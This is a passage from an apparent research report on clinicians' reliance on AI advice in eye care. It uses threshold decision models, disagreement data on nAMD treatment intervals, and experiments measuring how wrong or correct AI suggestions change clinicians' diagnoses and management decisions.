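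Shortening the interval is a mistake only if the eye is stable, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Leaving the interval alone is a mistake only if the eye is active, so its expected cost is p × C_under. The two are equal when p reaches

p* = C_over / (C_over + C_under)

Above p*, the clinician should act as though the eye is active, and below it as though the eye is stable. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two possible errors, so setting it doesn't require an absolute value for sight.

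The idea dates from 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described a threshold for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Substituting C_under for B and C_over for H gives the formula used here.

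For the 81-year-old, p is 4 out of 59, or 6.8%. If undertreatment is 10 times as bad as overtreatment, the threshold p* is 1/11, or 9.1%. Her probability is below that, so the decision follows the AI's reading of "stable". If undertreatment is 20 times as bad, p* is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the decision follows the clinician's reading of "active". The decision changes at a ratio of about 14.

The same calculation gives a less intuitive result when only the AI's assessment is "active". The AI is right barely half the time in these cases, but the rule still favors its advice if undertreatment is at least as harmful as overtreatment, which few people would dispute. This makes the decision easier than in the disagreements where the AI is right 93% of the time.

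A ratio above about 23 would mean shortening the interval even when the clinician and the AI both classify the eye as stable, because 4.2% of those eyes were active. On these figures, the clinician's opinion changes the decision for an eye the AI classifies as stable only if the ratio is between about 14 and 23.

The ratios of 10 and 20 are illustrative rather than measured. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, which applies the same model to another disease, notes that there is no consensus on how best to determine the threshold. Both ratios imply far more caution than the English clinics showed. Of the eyes those clinics called stable, 18.4% were active, and treating such eyes as stable makes sense only if undertreatment is less than about 4.4 times as harmful as overtreatment. The clinics did not know the 18.4% figure, so the 4.4 ratio does not show how much they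 valued sight. But C_under is an average over every eye the reading centre would call active, including many that would lose nothing by waiting another two weeks. The true ratio may therefore be lower than the fear of blindness suggests, and a lower ratio favours accepting the AI's "stable".

### How much four eyes can prove

The exact 95% interval around 4 out of 59 is about 1.9% to 16.5%. At the lower end, the rule would favor the clinician's "active" only if undertreatment were more than 50 times as harmful as overtreatment. At the upper end, a ratio of just over 5 would be enough. The data are therefore compatible with either answer at both ratios used above.

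The result is just as sensitive to the reading centre's judgement. If its graders had called two more of the 59 eyes active, the share would be 10.2% and the answer at a ratio of 10 would change. Two fewer would change the answer at a ratio of 20. Narrowing the interval to about two percentage points either side would take some 600 such disagreements, or more than 5,000 visits at the rate seen in England.

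Another hospital may also get a very different number. In the German study of deepeye, Rothaus and colleagues found 72 disagreements between doctor and software in 429 examinations. Senior specialists, who did not know which opinion was whose, reversed the doctor's decision in only 12 of them. In 39 of the 72, the doctor chose to inject and the software advised waiting. The senior specialists thought about nine in ten of those eyes needed the injection. The paper's counts of reversals do not quite reconcile, but the discrepancy is too small to affect this. In England, the matching figure was 6.8%.

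Several differences could explain the contrast. The German doctors were experienced retina specialists, while the English clinics had mixed staff. The German software analysed only one scan, while the English software compared two. The senior specialists who set the German reference standard also used the same full records as the treating doctors, so they had more reason to agree with them. It is hard to say which difference matters most. The four-cell table describes one tool in two services, so a clinic that wants to use the rule needs its own table.

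### What changes the answer for one patient

The 6.8% is an average for eyes like those in the study. A clinician can depart from it either because the probability is different for this eye or because the consequences of treating or not treating are different for this patient.

A bad scan changes the probability. If the 81-year-old's scan is so dim that the software's measurement is meaningless, the AI's "stable" is not evidence, and the best available probability is 41.5%, the figure for all eyes that the English clinics called active. That is far above both thresholds, so the clinician should override. If the patient is still in the building, it is better to repeat the scan, because that takes only minutes and Pauker and Kassirer's threshold is meant for decisions where no further diagnostic information is available.

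For a patient unlike those tested, or one with severe short sight or a large pigment epithelial detachment, the probability is unknown. In these cases, the table gives no reason to trust the AI over the clinician, whose own reading should carry more weight.

If the patient has already lost the sight of her right eye, an unnecessary injection in the left does about as much harm as before, but losing vision in that eye would do much more. If that triples the ratio of harms from 10 to 30, p* falls to 3.2%, and even an eye that both the clinician and the AI call stable is above the threshold. Few clinicians would lengthen the interval for such a patient because of a "stable" label, and under this rule they would be right not to.

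The balance of harms can also shift the other way. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily the patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. For a frail patient who dreads each injection and gives its burden double weight, a ratio of 10 falls to 5 and p* rises to 16.7%.

Facts that the AI lacks are the most common reason to override and the easiest to misuse. Suppose the clinician sees a fresh haemorrhage when examining the eye, and this sign is three times as common in active eyes as in stable ones (an invented figure). The odds of active disease triple from 4:55 to 12:55, and the probability rises from 6.8% to about 18%. At a ratio of 10, that is enough to override the AI.

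However, the clinicians who made the 59 "active" calls also had the history and the vision test, and could examine the patient. Their calls already reflected that information, and the reading centre still found active disease in only four of the eyes (6.8%). That figure therefore already includes ordinary reasons for caution, such as a two-letter drop in vision, and counting them again would exaggerate the risk. A fact justifies a higher estimate only if it is stronger than the usual reasons for an "active" call, or if it is of a kind the reading centre could not see, such as a haemorrhage visible only on examination.

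### Two opinions from the same scan

A clinic without its own four-cell table can combine the separate track records of its clinicians and its software only if the two make their errors independently.

In the English data, the AI classified 11.5% of active eyes and 78.5% of stable ones as stable, so a "stable" result from the AI divides the odds of active disease by 6.8. The clinics classified 46.9% of active eyes and 22.0% of stable ones as active, so an "active" result from a clinic multiplies the odds by 2.1. Applying both to the overall odds of 130 to 391 gives a 9.4% probability of active disease when the AI classifies an eye as stable and the clinic classifies it as active. The actual share of these eyes with active disease was 6.8%. The difference could be chance, but it is enough to reverse the decision at a ratio of 10. When both classified the eye as active, the same method predicts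 74.5%, and the actual share was 64.8%.

The method overstates what agreement proves because the clinics and the AI tended to be wrong about the same eyes. Both were wrong at 42 visits, compared with about 29 expected if their errors were unrelated, which is unsurprising because they were reading the same scans. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a decision-maker can guarantee an improvement when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the human's. In England the errors were positively correlated, so this result does not guarantee that combining the two judgments would help.

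*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying mistake correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's advice as fresh evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. In the paper's mathematical model, the effect of the advice depends on how much of the AI's information the human already has. With little overlap, even an imperfect user benefits. With moderate overlap, a strong AI helps but a weak one makes the user worse. With high overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, so the choice is between the human alone and the AI alone. These results are theoretical, and nobody has measured the overlap for retinal scans.

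There is good experimental evidence of the mistake itself, though, from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the panel opinion of five chest specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its output moved their estimates 18.3% closer to it but did not improve their average accuracy. They became more accurate when the AI gave a disease a low probability and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one.

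To find out why, the researchers modelled how each radiologist combined the two sources:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

An ideal reasoner would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count the AI's view as evidence only to the extent that it added to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26, d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's view as independent of their own. So they gave the AI too little weight and counted the shared evidence twice. Clinical history, by contrast, which the AI had not used, brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's. This supports the idea that a clinician contributes most through facts that the software does not have.

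In an ordinary clinic, the clinician may see the AI's report before forming a view, which affects how to interpret a disagreement. The clinicians in the English study never saw the AI's output, so they judged independently of it. Once a clinician has read "stable" in the report, their answer depends partly on the eye and partly on how readily they defer to software. In the study, the clinics were right at 57 of the 99 visits where the AI was wrong. If seeing the AI's answer had persuaded clinicians to abandon a third of those correct judgements, 19 AI errors would have gone unchallenged and been recorded as agreements.

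The disagreements that remain are also hard to interpret. A clinician who insists on "active" after seeing "stable" may have unusually strong evidence, or may distrust the software in general. Only strong evidence would raise the probability that the eye is active above 6.8%, but the record doesn't show which reason applied. The table is safe to apply only to a judgement made before the clinician sees the AI's answer, which is one argument for recording that judgement first.

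### When the team beats the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations so that different tasks can be compared.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
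|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI advice than without it, but the team usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows matter most for eye care. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The proposed explanation is that people are better at knowing when to trust themselves on tasks they are good at. That is plausible,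 but the meta-analysis did not test it.

If this pattern holds, AI advice should make the English clinics better than they were but not as good as the software alone, at least by the reading centre's standard. The German specialists, who were better than their software, could hope for a real gain from working with it. Both predictions are tentative because results varied enormously between the experiments, many participants were students or online workers, and few of the tasks resembled a macular clinic. For now, comparing AI-assisted clinicians with unaided clinicians is more practical in nAMD than comparing them with the software alone, because the approved OCT products leave the decision to a clinician.

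Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues think dividing the work in advance is more promising, but only three of the experiments tried it, and their average gain (0.22) could easily be due to chance.

### Letting software choose who decides

Agarwal and colleagues come to a similar view from their X-ray data. Given how radiologists actually used the AI's advice, the best arrangement sent most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, a member of that team, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separating the roles of radiologists and AI, in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

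Learning to defer is a family of methods for training software to decide which cases to handle itself and which to hand to a clinician. "Defer" here means that the software defers to the clinician, the reverse of its meaning in this report's title. An older approach, in use since 1970, lets the software decline any case on which its confidence is low. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) belongs to a newer line of work that also takes the expert's strengths into account. The training data include the expert's past answers as well as the correct ones, so the software can learn to keep a low-confidence case if the expert is likely to do even worse.

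*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the cases where the human is right and the AI wrong the "opportunity", and the reverse cases the "risk". In the English data, the opportunity was 57 visits and the risk was 113. Always choosing the correct opinion when the two differed would have raised accuracy from the AI's 81% of visits to 92%. Sending every disagreement to the clinician would have lowered it to the clinics' 70%.

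Real referees fall somewhere between, and most of the evidence comes from stored records. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) adds a measure of the software's uncertainty to a method that learns when to defer to experts. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs from X-rays, the method referred 36% of patients to experts. Without the measure, it had to refer 69% to reach the same accuracy score. Google DeepMind (2023) describes CoDoC, a system that decides when an AI should defer to a clinician, but presents it in a "hypothetical medical setting".

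For nAMD, Rothaus and colleagues tried a simpler version that uses only the software's score. They estimated that a deepeye score of about 33 corresponded to a 20% chance that the doctor would inject, and a score of about 64 to an 80% chance. Examinations that scored between the two, 21.6% of those eligible, went to a human. Accuracy on the rest was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% when the software was used for every case.

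These limits treat the two errors as equally bad, because they allow up to a 20% chance of error in either direction. If missing a needed injection is 10 times as harmful as giving a needless one, and a clinician's review is the same burden for any case, then a 20% chance of a needless injection is only as bad as a 2% chance of a missed one. The lower limit would have to drop from 20% to 2%, and many more scans would go to a clinician. Under the existing limits, the software would have recommended "watch-and-wait" without referral in 219 examinations, and 20 of those eyes (9%) needed an injection.

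## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

The four-cell table describes clinicians who had not seen the AI's answer. Experiments with wrong advice can show how often clinicians give up a correct judgement after seeing the advice.

In nearly all such experiments in eye care, clinicians name a disease or decide whether to refer a patient. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily clinicians abandon a correct view than of how many patients with nAMD would get the wrong treatment interval.

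### Gains from right advice and losses from wrong advice

The clearest test concerns keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. Either an infection or the patient's own immune system can cause it, and the two can look alike. Clinicians need to tell them apart because steroid drops calm an immune reaction but can make an infection worse.

Maehara, Ueno and colleagues (2025), in *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, asked 23 ophthalmologists to sort photographs of 60 cases into these two types. The ophthalmologists then sorted them again with the output of CorneAI, a program that gives a likelihood for each of nine conditions of the front of the eye. CorneAI had classified all 60 correctly, so the researchers edited its output for 18 of them to favour the wrong diagnosis. They chose photographs in which the two types were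 hard to tell apart.

| | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 42 photographs with correct advice | 83.3% | 92.1% |
| 18 photographs with wrong advice | 56.3% | 38.2% |
| All 60 photographs | 75.2% | 75.9% |

The percentages amount to about 85 more right answers where the advice was correct and 75 fewer where it was wrong, out of 1,380 answers in each round. The gains and losses nearly cancel out in the bottom row. Both figures are net changes, since one doctor's switch to the right answer offsets another's switch away from it.

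Correct advice raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 18.1. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, the tool would raise overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of its answers were wrong (8.8 / (8.8 + 18.1) = 33%). The researchers had set the error rate at 30%, close to that point, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. At CorneAI's usual accuracy of 86%, the same effects would produce a gain of about five points. These estimates are rough because the wrong advice was concentrated on hard photographs.

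The same group found a larger gain with CorneAI's real output. In *Artificial intelligence support improves diagnosis accuracy in anterior segment eye diseases* (Maehara, Ueno and colleagues, 2025), 40 ophthalmologists sorted 100 photographs into all nine categories, first alone and then, two to four weeks later, with the software. Their accuracy rose from 79.2% to 88.8%, compared with 86% for the software alone. It is less common for clinicians using AI to be more accurate than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone.

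Even there, the benefit depended on the software being right. On 26 of the photographs, fewer than 70% of the ophthalmologists' unaided answers had been correct. Accuracy improved on the 19 where CorneAI's suggestion was correct, but not on the seven where it was wrong.

In both studies, clinicians took the unaided test first, so familiarity with the photographs may explain part of the improvement, but it can't easily explain why accuracy fell when the advice was wrong.

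### Counting individual switches

In a different design, each clinician commits to a diagnosis, then sees the AI's answer and can revise their own. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) used this design in a preprint, *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*, to test ReVision, a retinal foundation model (a general-purpose model that can be adapted to many tasks). They trained it on nearly 486,000 retinal photographs and specialists' reports on them.

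Thirty-three ophthalmologists each diagnosed 154 photographs covering 21 conditions. They then saw the five diseases and five lesions that ReVision rated most likely, along with heatmaps showing where the signs of disease were, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%.

Of the revisions, 70.4% replaced a wrong diagnosis with the right one, 6.3% replaced a right one with a wrong one, and 23.3% were wrong both before and after. Beneficial revisions outnumbered harmful ones by about 11 to 1.

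The 6.3% makes readers look more resistant to wrong advice than they were. It is a share of all revisions, whereas a reader could be talked out of a right answer only when the AI disagreed with it, which was uncommon. The published percentages make it possible to estimate how often readers gave way in that situation. A gain of 14.8 points across 5,082 readings is about 750 extra right answers. Every 100 revisions produced a net gain of 64 right answers, so there must have been about 1,170 revisions and 3,910 readings left unchanged. Applying the percentages that Guo and colleagues report for each group gives these approximate counts:

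| | Reader kept the first diagnosis | Reader changed it |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, AI wrong | 140 | 70, now wrong |
| First diagnosis wrong, AI offered a possible correction | 760 | 830, now right |

Most of the remaining 3,300 or so readings were correct diagnoses that the AI confirmed.

When a reader was right and the AI was wrong, the reader switched to a wrong answer about a third of the time, assuming that every such switch followed a wrong suggestion. The previous section's estimate of how many AI errors would go unchallenged in the English clinics was based on the same fraction. That assumption now looks reasonable, although diagnosing a photograph is a different task from comparing two scans.

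Under-reliance was the larger problem for these readers. They kept about 760 wrong diagnoses despite a suggestion that might have corrected them, roughly ten times the number of right answers they gave up. That figure may overstate the missed opportunity, because readers can easily pass over a correct diagnosis ranked fourth on the AI's list. Even so, a warning to distrust ReVision would probably have made these readers less accurate.

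### Errors the clinician might have made anyway

Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, used OCT scans and real AI mistakes. Thirty optometrists at Moorfields each assessed 30 patients with suspected retinal disease and chose one of ten diagnoses for each. For ten patients, they had the scan, a retinal photograph and basic clinical details. For another ten, they also had the AI's probability for each diagnosis. For the remaining ten, they had all of this and the coloured segmentation overlay.

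The researchers picked the cases so that the AI would be wrong in 20% of them and ambiguous in 40%, meaning that it gave more than one diagnosis a high probability. Nobody told the optometrists how accurate the AI was.

| | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 242 of 300 (81%) |
| AI diagnosis | 199 of 210 | 25 of 90 | 224 of 300 (75%) |
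| AI diagnosis and overlay | 174 of 210 | 30 of 90 | 204 of 300 (68%) |

(The table counts the AI as wrong in three cases out of ten instead of the planned two. The paper doesn't explain why, but an ambiguous output whose top diagnosis differed from the reference standard may have been counted as an error.)

When the optometrists saw the AI's diagnosis, they gave 65 wrong answers on the cases it got wrong, and 58 of those matched the AI's diagnosis. When they also saw the overlay, 53 of 60 wrong answers matched. These matches may be weaker evidence of automation bias than they appear, because a scan that misleads the software could also mislead a person working alone. The keratitis experiment allowed only two answers, so every wrong answer after wrong advice matched the AI's, but nearly 44% of answers on those photographs had been wrong before the doctors saw any advice.

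The main paper doesn't report how the optometrists did without AI on the three cases matched to the ones the AI got wrong. It reports only their total without AI, which was 58 errors. Even if all 58 were on those three cases, the optometrists would still have gotten 32 of 90 answers right, compared with 25 when they saw the AI's diagnosis on the cases it got wrong.

The real difference was probably larger. If correct advice did no harm, the optometrists got at most 199 of the other 210 right without AI, and therefore at least 43 of the 90. Seeing a wrong diagnosis would then have reduced the number of right answers in those 90 by at least 18, from 48% or more to 28%.

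This estimate depends on how well the researchers matched the cases. Each patient appeared in only one of the three formats, so the study compares answers about different scans that a specialist judged similar. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that no two cases are identical. With ten cases per format, one or two unusually hard ones could change the totals noticeably.

### When the AI may have been right

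The reference standard in this study was the diagnosis an ophthalmologist made after examining the patient in person. This is a sensible choice, but a consultant who reviewed the 30 cases thought half of them were ambiguous on the scan.

The main difficulty was epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar-like tissue on the surface of the retina. A faint one may never affect sight, so one doctor might record it and another might call the eye normal, and both would be defensible. The people who labelled the segmentation software's training scans had to mark every trace of membrane, whereas a doctor in clinic would usually mention it only if it mattered.

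The difference between 81% without AI and 75% with the AI's diagnosis was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the three cases of epiretinal membrane. Some of the optometrists who appear to have followed wrong AI advice may therefore have given a reasonable answer. The fall to 68% with the overlay is statistically much clearer (p < 0.001 against no AI), although the same dispute affects some of those cases.

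The keratitis experiment largely avoids this problem. The researchers used only cases on which three corneal specialists agreed, and they knew which advice was wrong because they had altered it themselves. But these invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

### Overlays and explanations

The overlay can help a clinician catch the software's mistakes, but it can also introduce errors. In the Moorfields experiment, optometrists gave 20 fewer right answers with the overlay than without it, even though the AI's diagnoses were no less accurate.

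The clinicians gave 25 fewer right answers on cases where the AI's diagnosis was correct, and five more on cases where it was wrong. Two cases account for 16 of the 25 lost answers.

In one case, the AI and the reference standard both called the eye normal, but the overlay marked small areas of epiretinal membrane. Seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. On the matched cases in the other formats, one or two gave a diagnosis other than normal. In the other case, the AI correctly diagnosed dry AMD, the form without leaking vessels, but the overlay marked some small dark spaces above a patch of atrophied retina as intraretinal fluid. Eleven optometrists diagnosed wet AMD. On the matched cases without an overlay, 29 of 30 diagnosed dry AMD.

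The second case resembles the everyday problem in nAMD. The dark spaces were degenerative pseudocysts. In the AI's first stage, a program marks the features. In the second, another program, trained on experts' judgements, interprets them together. The second stage had learned to discount marks like these, but the overlay still displayed them. A product that only measures fluid has no second stage, so the clinician has to discount them.

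The optometrists reported more trust in the AI when they saw the overlay (p = 0.029), even though they agreed with its diagnosis less often. They seem to have trusted the overlay's colours more than the AI's diagnosis. A clinic could not have found this out by asking its staff whether they trusted the tool.

*The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested written or graphical explanations of AI advice with 87 optometrists deciding on referrals for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. An AI trained on clinical data may rely on assumptions that do not hold for a particular patient, while the optometrist knows the patient but lacks a specialist's expertise. The researchers hoped that explanations would let optometrists check the AI's assumptions against what they knew about the patient.

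They compared intrinsic and post-hoc explanations. An intrinsic explanation comes from a model whose workings people can read directly, such as a score that adds two points for raised eye pressure and three for a thinned nerve layer, where the list of points is the whole calculation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that estimates which facts mattered most after a more opaque model has made its prediction. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that such estimates do not reproduce the model's computation and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

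The optometrists were right 51% of the time on their own and 60% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Neither kind of explanation improved on advice given without one. Post-hoc explanations made the optometrists more likely to follow wrong recommendations. Both kinds also increased anchoring, moving referral decisions closer to the AI's than advice without an explanation did.

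One plausible reason is that an explanation of a wrong recommendation can consist entirely of true statements. If the patient's eye pressure is high, a display that highlights it seems convincing even when the pressure has a harmless cause. The optometrist can confirm that the pressure is high, but that doesn't show whether the model weighted it correctly.

Under-reliance was also substantial. If the AI's 80% accuracy held for the cases the optometrists saw with its help, it was right on 80 of every 100 cases and they were right on 60. They must then have answered wrongly on at least 20 cases where the AI was right, rejecting at least a quarter of its correct recommendations. The explanations seem to have left the optometrists less sure when to trust the AI, which is also what Gomez and colleagues conclude.

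### Experience

The eye studies give mixed evidence on whether experienced clinicians can be relied on to reject bad advice. Carmichael and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between more and less experienced optometrists, although the less experienced ones trusted the AI more. In the ReVision study, trainees changed 75.4% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's top suggestion, while experts changed 42.6%.

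The experts' resistance did not make them more accurate than the other groups. Trainees' accuracy rose from 51.5% to 75.5%, and every group finished between 72% and 76%. Frequent deference was a good policy for the trainees because the AI was usually right when they were wrong. It would be a poor policy with a weaker tool, and these results don't show whether the trainees would have noticed that the tool was weaker.

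The keratitis study separates doctors by specialty as well as seniority. These are their scores on the 18 photographs with wrong advice:

| | Right without AI | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 residents | 53.1% | 32.7% |
| 7 board-certified ophthalmologists | 58.7% | 30.2% |
| 7 corneal specialists | 60.3% | 53.2% |

Maehara and colleagues conclude that the corneal specialists were not misled, which they credit to the specialists' superior diagnostic ability. The first claim is too strong, because the seven-point fall (p = 0.11) could be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. It included only seven specialists, who gave 126 answers in each round.

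The explanation is also doubtful. Without AI, the specialists did only slightly better on these photographs than the board-certified ophthalmologists, so they can't have resisted the advice simply because they knew the answers. They may have been better at judging when to keep their own opinion, which would fit the explanation Vaccaro and colleagues propose for why some teams do better than either the human or the AI alone.

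The board-certified doctors lost more accuracy than the residents, even though they had been in ophthalmology for an average of 7.4 years, compared with 2.9 for the residents. General seniority therefore seems to offer little protection against wrong advice. Experience with the particular disease may offer more, but a difference between groups of seven is weak evidence for a staffing rule.

### Errors after a run of good advice

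In a clinic, the first serious error may come after weeks of sound advice. Most eye experiments do not reproduce this pattern, but a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues partly did. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

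Radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions, but very experienced radiologists still chose the wrong category in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

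The size of the fall needs careful interpretation because the comparison is between right and wrong advice, with no unaided baseline, so it combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. The result is still worrying for a tool with a good record, because a clinic would see far more than ten correct answers in a morning.

High error rates in experiments can bias the results in both directions. Planting many wrong answers exaggerates the total harm, since a real product would make fewer. It may also make clinicians more suspicious than they would be at work, so the experiment would underestimate how readily they follow a rare error. The optometrists at Moorfields showed little of this suspicion. After using the AI's diagnoses without the overlay, 13 said they trusted the AI, 16 were neutral and one distrusted it, although it had been wrong in three cases out of ten.

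The eye experiments also provide little evidence about omission errors. The closest evidence is a small eye-tracking study of breast screening that Sánchez reviews, in which ten readers from the NHS screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The test set contained many more such misses than a normal screening list, but the result still adds to the worry about nAMD tools that label an active eye "stable".

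### Training and time pressure

According to Sánchez, all 44 doctors in a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model when they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put clinically important errors into the model's suggestions on three of the cases. Despite their training, those doctors reasoned less accurately than the ones who received unaltered suggestions.

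Bad advice still influenced the doctors after they took the course, so training alone is not a sufficient safeguard for a clinic. The trial gives no reason to cancel training, though, because it had no untrained group for comparison and the course may have helped.

The best evidence on time pressure comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

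AI advice improved the estimates on average, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI followed its advice and got the answer wrong. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of genetic test needs. As with ReVision, the 7% is a share of all the assisted estimates, including many where the AI was correct, so it understates how often wrong advice misled the experts.

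The time limit made the errors resulting from these reversals larger, but it did not make the reversals more common. The experts also moved further towards the AI's number when hurried.

As with a treatment interval, the answer here is a number, so researchers can measure how far the advice pulls it. They often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

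The clinician who moved from eight weeks to eleven after a suggestion of fourteen gave the advice a weight of (11 − 8) / (14 − 8), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice.

In the study's statistical model, the AI's estimate influenced the expert's final estimate nearly as much as the expert's first one did, and slightly more under time pressure than without it. The paper calls this anchoring, but some movement towards the AI's estimate is sensible. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually better than relying on either alone, so a weight near one half is a mistake only if the advice is poor or largely repeats what the clinician already knows. The extra weight given to the AI under time pressure is a problem because the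 experts had no better evidence that it was right.

Greater professional experience and greater confidence in unaided estimates were associated with less reliance on the AI, while greater confidence in AI-assisted estimates was associated with more. A clinician who feels sure after reading the software's report may feel that way because the report was reassuring, so this confidence is a poor test of whether to defer.

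### From naming a disease to choosing an interval

A clinician can read an image correctly and still change the management plan because of wrong AI advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* measured trainee radiologists' image readings and management decisions separately in a breast-imaging simulation. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, the trainees' accuracy in assigning BI-RADS categories fell only slightly, a drop that could have been due to chance, but their management decisions became significantly less accurate. In 19.4% of the cases where they had identified the correct category, they changed their management plan to follow the AI's mistake.

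If the same is true in eye care, diagnostic experiments underestimate the harm from wrong advice. The clinician seeing the 81-year-old patient might notice that the patient's subretinal fluid has increased, record this in the notes, and still book her to return in ten weeks because the report reads "stable". An experiment that measured only whether the clinician detected the increase would record no error.

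Clinicians treating nAMD might resist wrong advice better than the doctors in these experiments because they already know the diagnosis, can compare the scan with the previous one, and have a treat-and-extend schedule that gives them an interval to fall back on. The diagnostic experiments did not test interval decisions, so it is not known which of these influences is stronger.

A study registered in Munich (NCT06817915) addresses nAMD treatment more directly. It compares clinicians' retreatment decisions before and after they see an AI report, so it can show whose decisions the report changed. To tell good changes from bad ones, the study would also need a reference standard independent of the report.

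Even a well-designed study of ordinary patients would include few of the most dangerous errors. In the English data, the clinics were right and the AI was wrong at 57 of 521 visits, so a clinician could have abandoned a correct decision at about one visit in nine. The AI called an active eye "stable" at only four of those 57 visits. At that rate, a study would need about 6,500 visits to find 50 eyes in which deferring to the AI would turn a correct "active" into a missed reactivation. A smaller study would have to select such eyes deliberately, as the diagnostic experiments did with their wrong answers.

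## Language models that propose management plans

Given a written case history, a large language model can write a whole management plan, including which tests to order, which drugs to prescribe, whether to operate and where to refer the patient. A clinician can check a fluid measurement by opening the overlay on one scan, but a plan is harder to check because it also depends on the history, the examination, drug doses and guidelines, which the scan doesn't show.

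*Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 51-year-old man with a dark, raised growth on his iris. AMIE, a medical language model from Google, gave iris melanoma as the most likely diagnosis and listed nine next steps. The list began with urgent referral to an eye-cancer specialist and an ultrasound scan, and went on to biopsy, radiotherapy or removal of the eye, genetic testing and patient education. Most ophthalmologists could endorse the referral at once, but fewer could say whether the genetic testing was worthwhile, and agreeing with the referral is not evidence that the testing is right.

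Language models also give fluent reasons for their plans, but a clinician can't judge a plan by the quality of those reasons alone. The glaucoma experiment described earlier suggests that true statements can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. *The Role of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a review, describes models that interpret images and reach the correct answer but give a flawed or invented account of what the image shows.

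### How AMIE changed ophthalmologists' diagnoses

Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) by adapting its Gemini model to medicine in general rather than to eye care. For each case, AMIE drafts an answer, searches the web, uses the results to critique the draft, and then rewrites it.

Five ophthalmologists wrote the study's 100 cases. Each case was designed to lead to one diagnosis, and any images were described in words. Nine other doctors read the cases: three residents, three fellows (doctors in further subspecialty training) and three consultants. One resident, one fellow and one consultant read each case, for a total of 300 readings. Each doctor first recorded up to three ranked diagnoses and a plan, then read AMIE's answer and could revise both.

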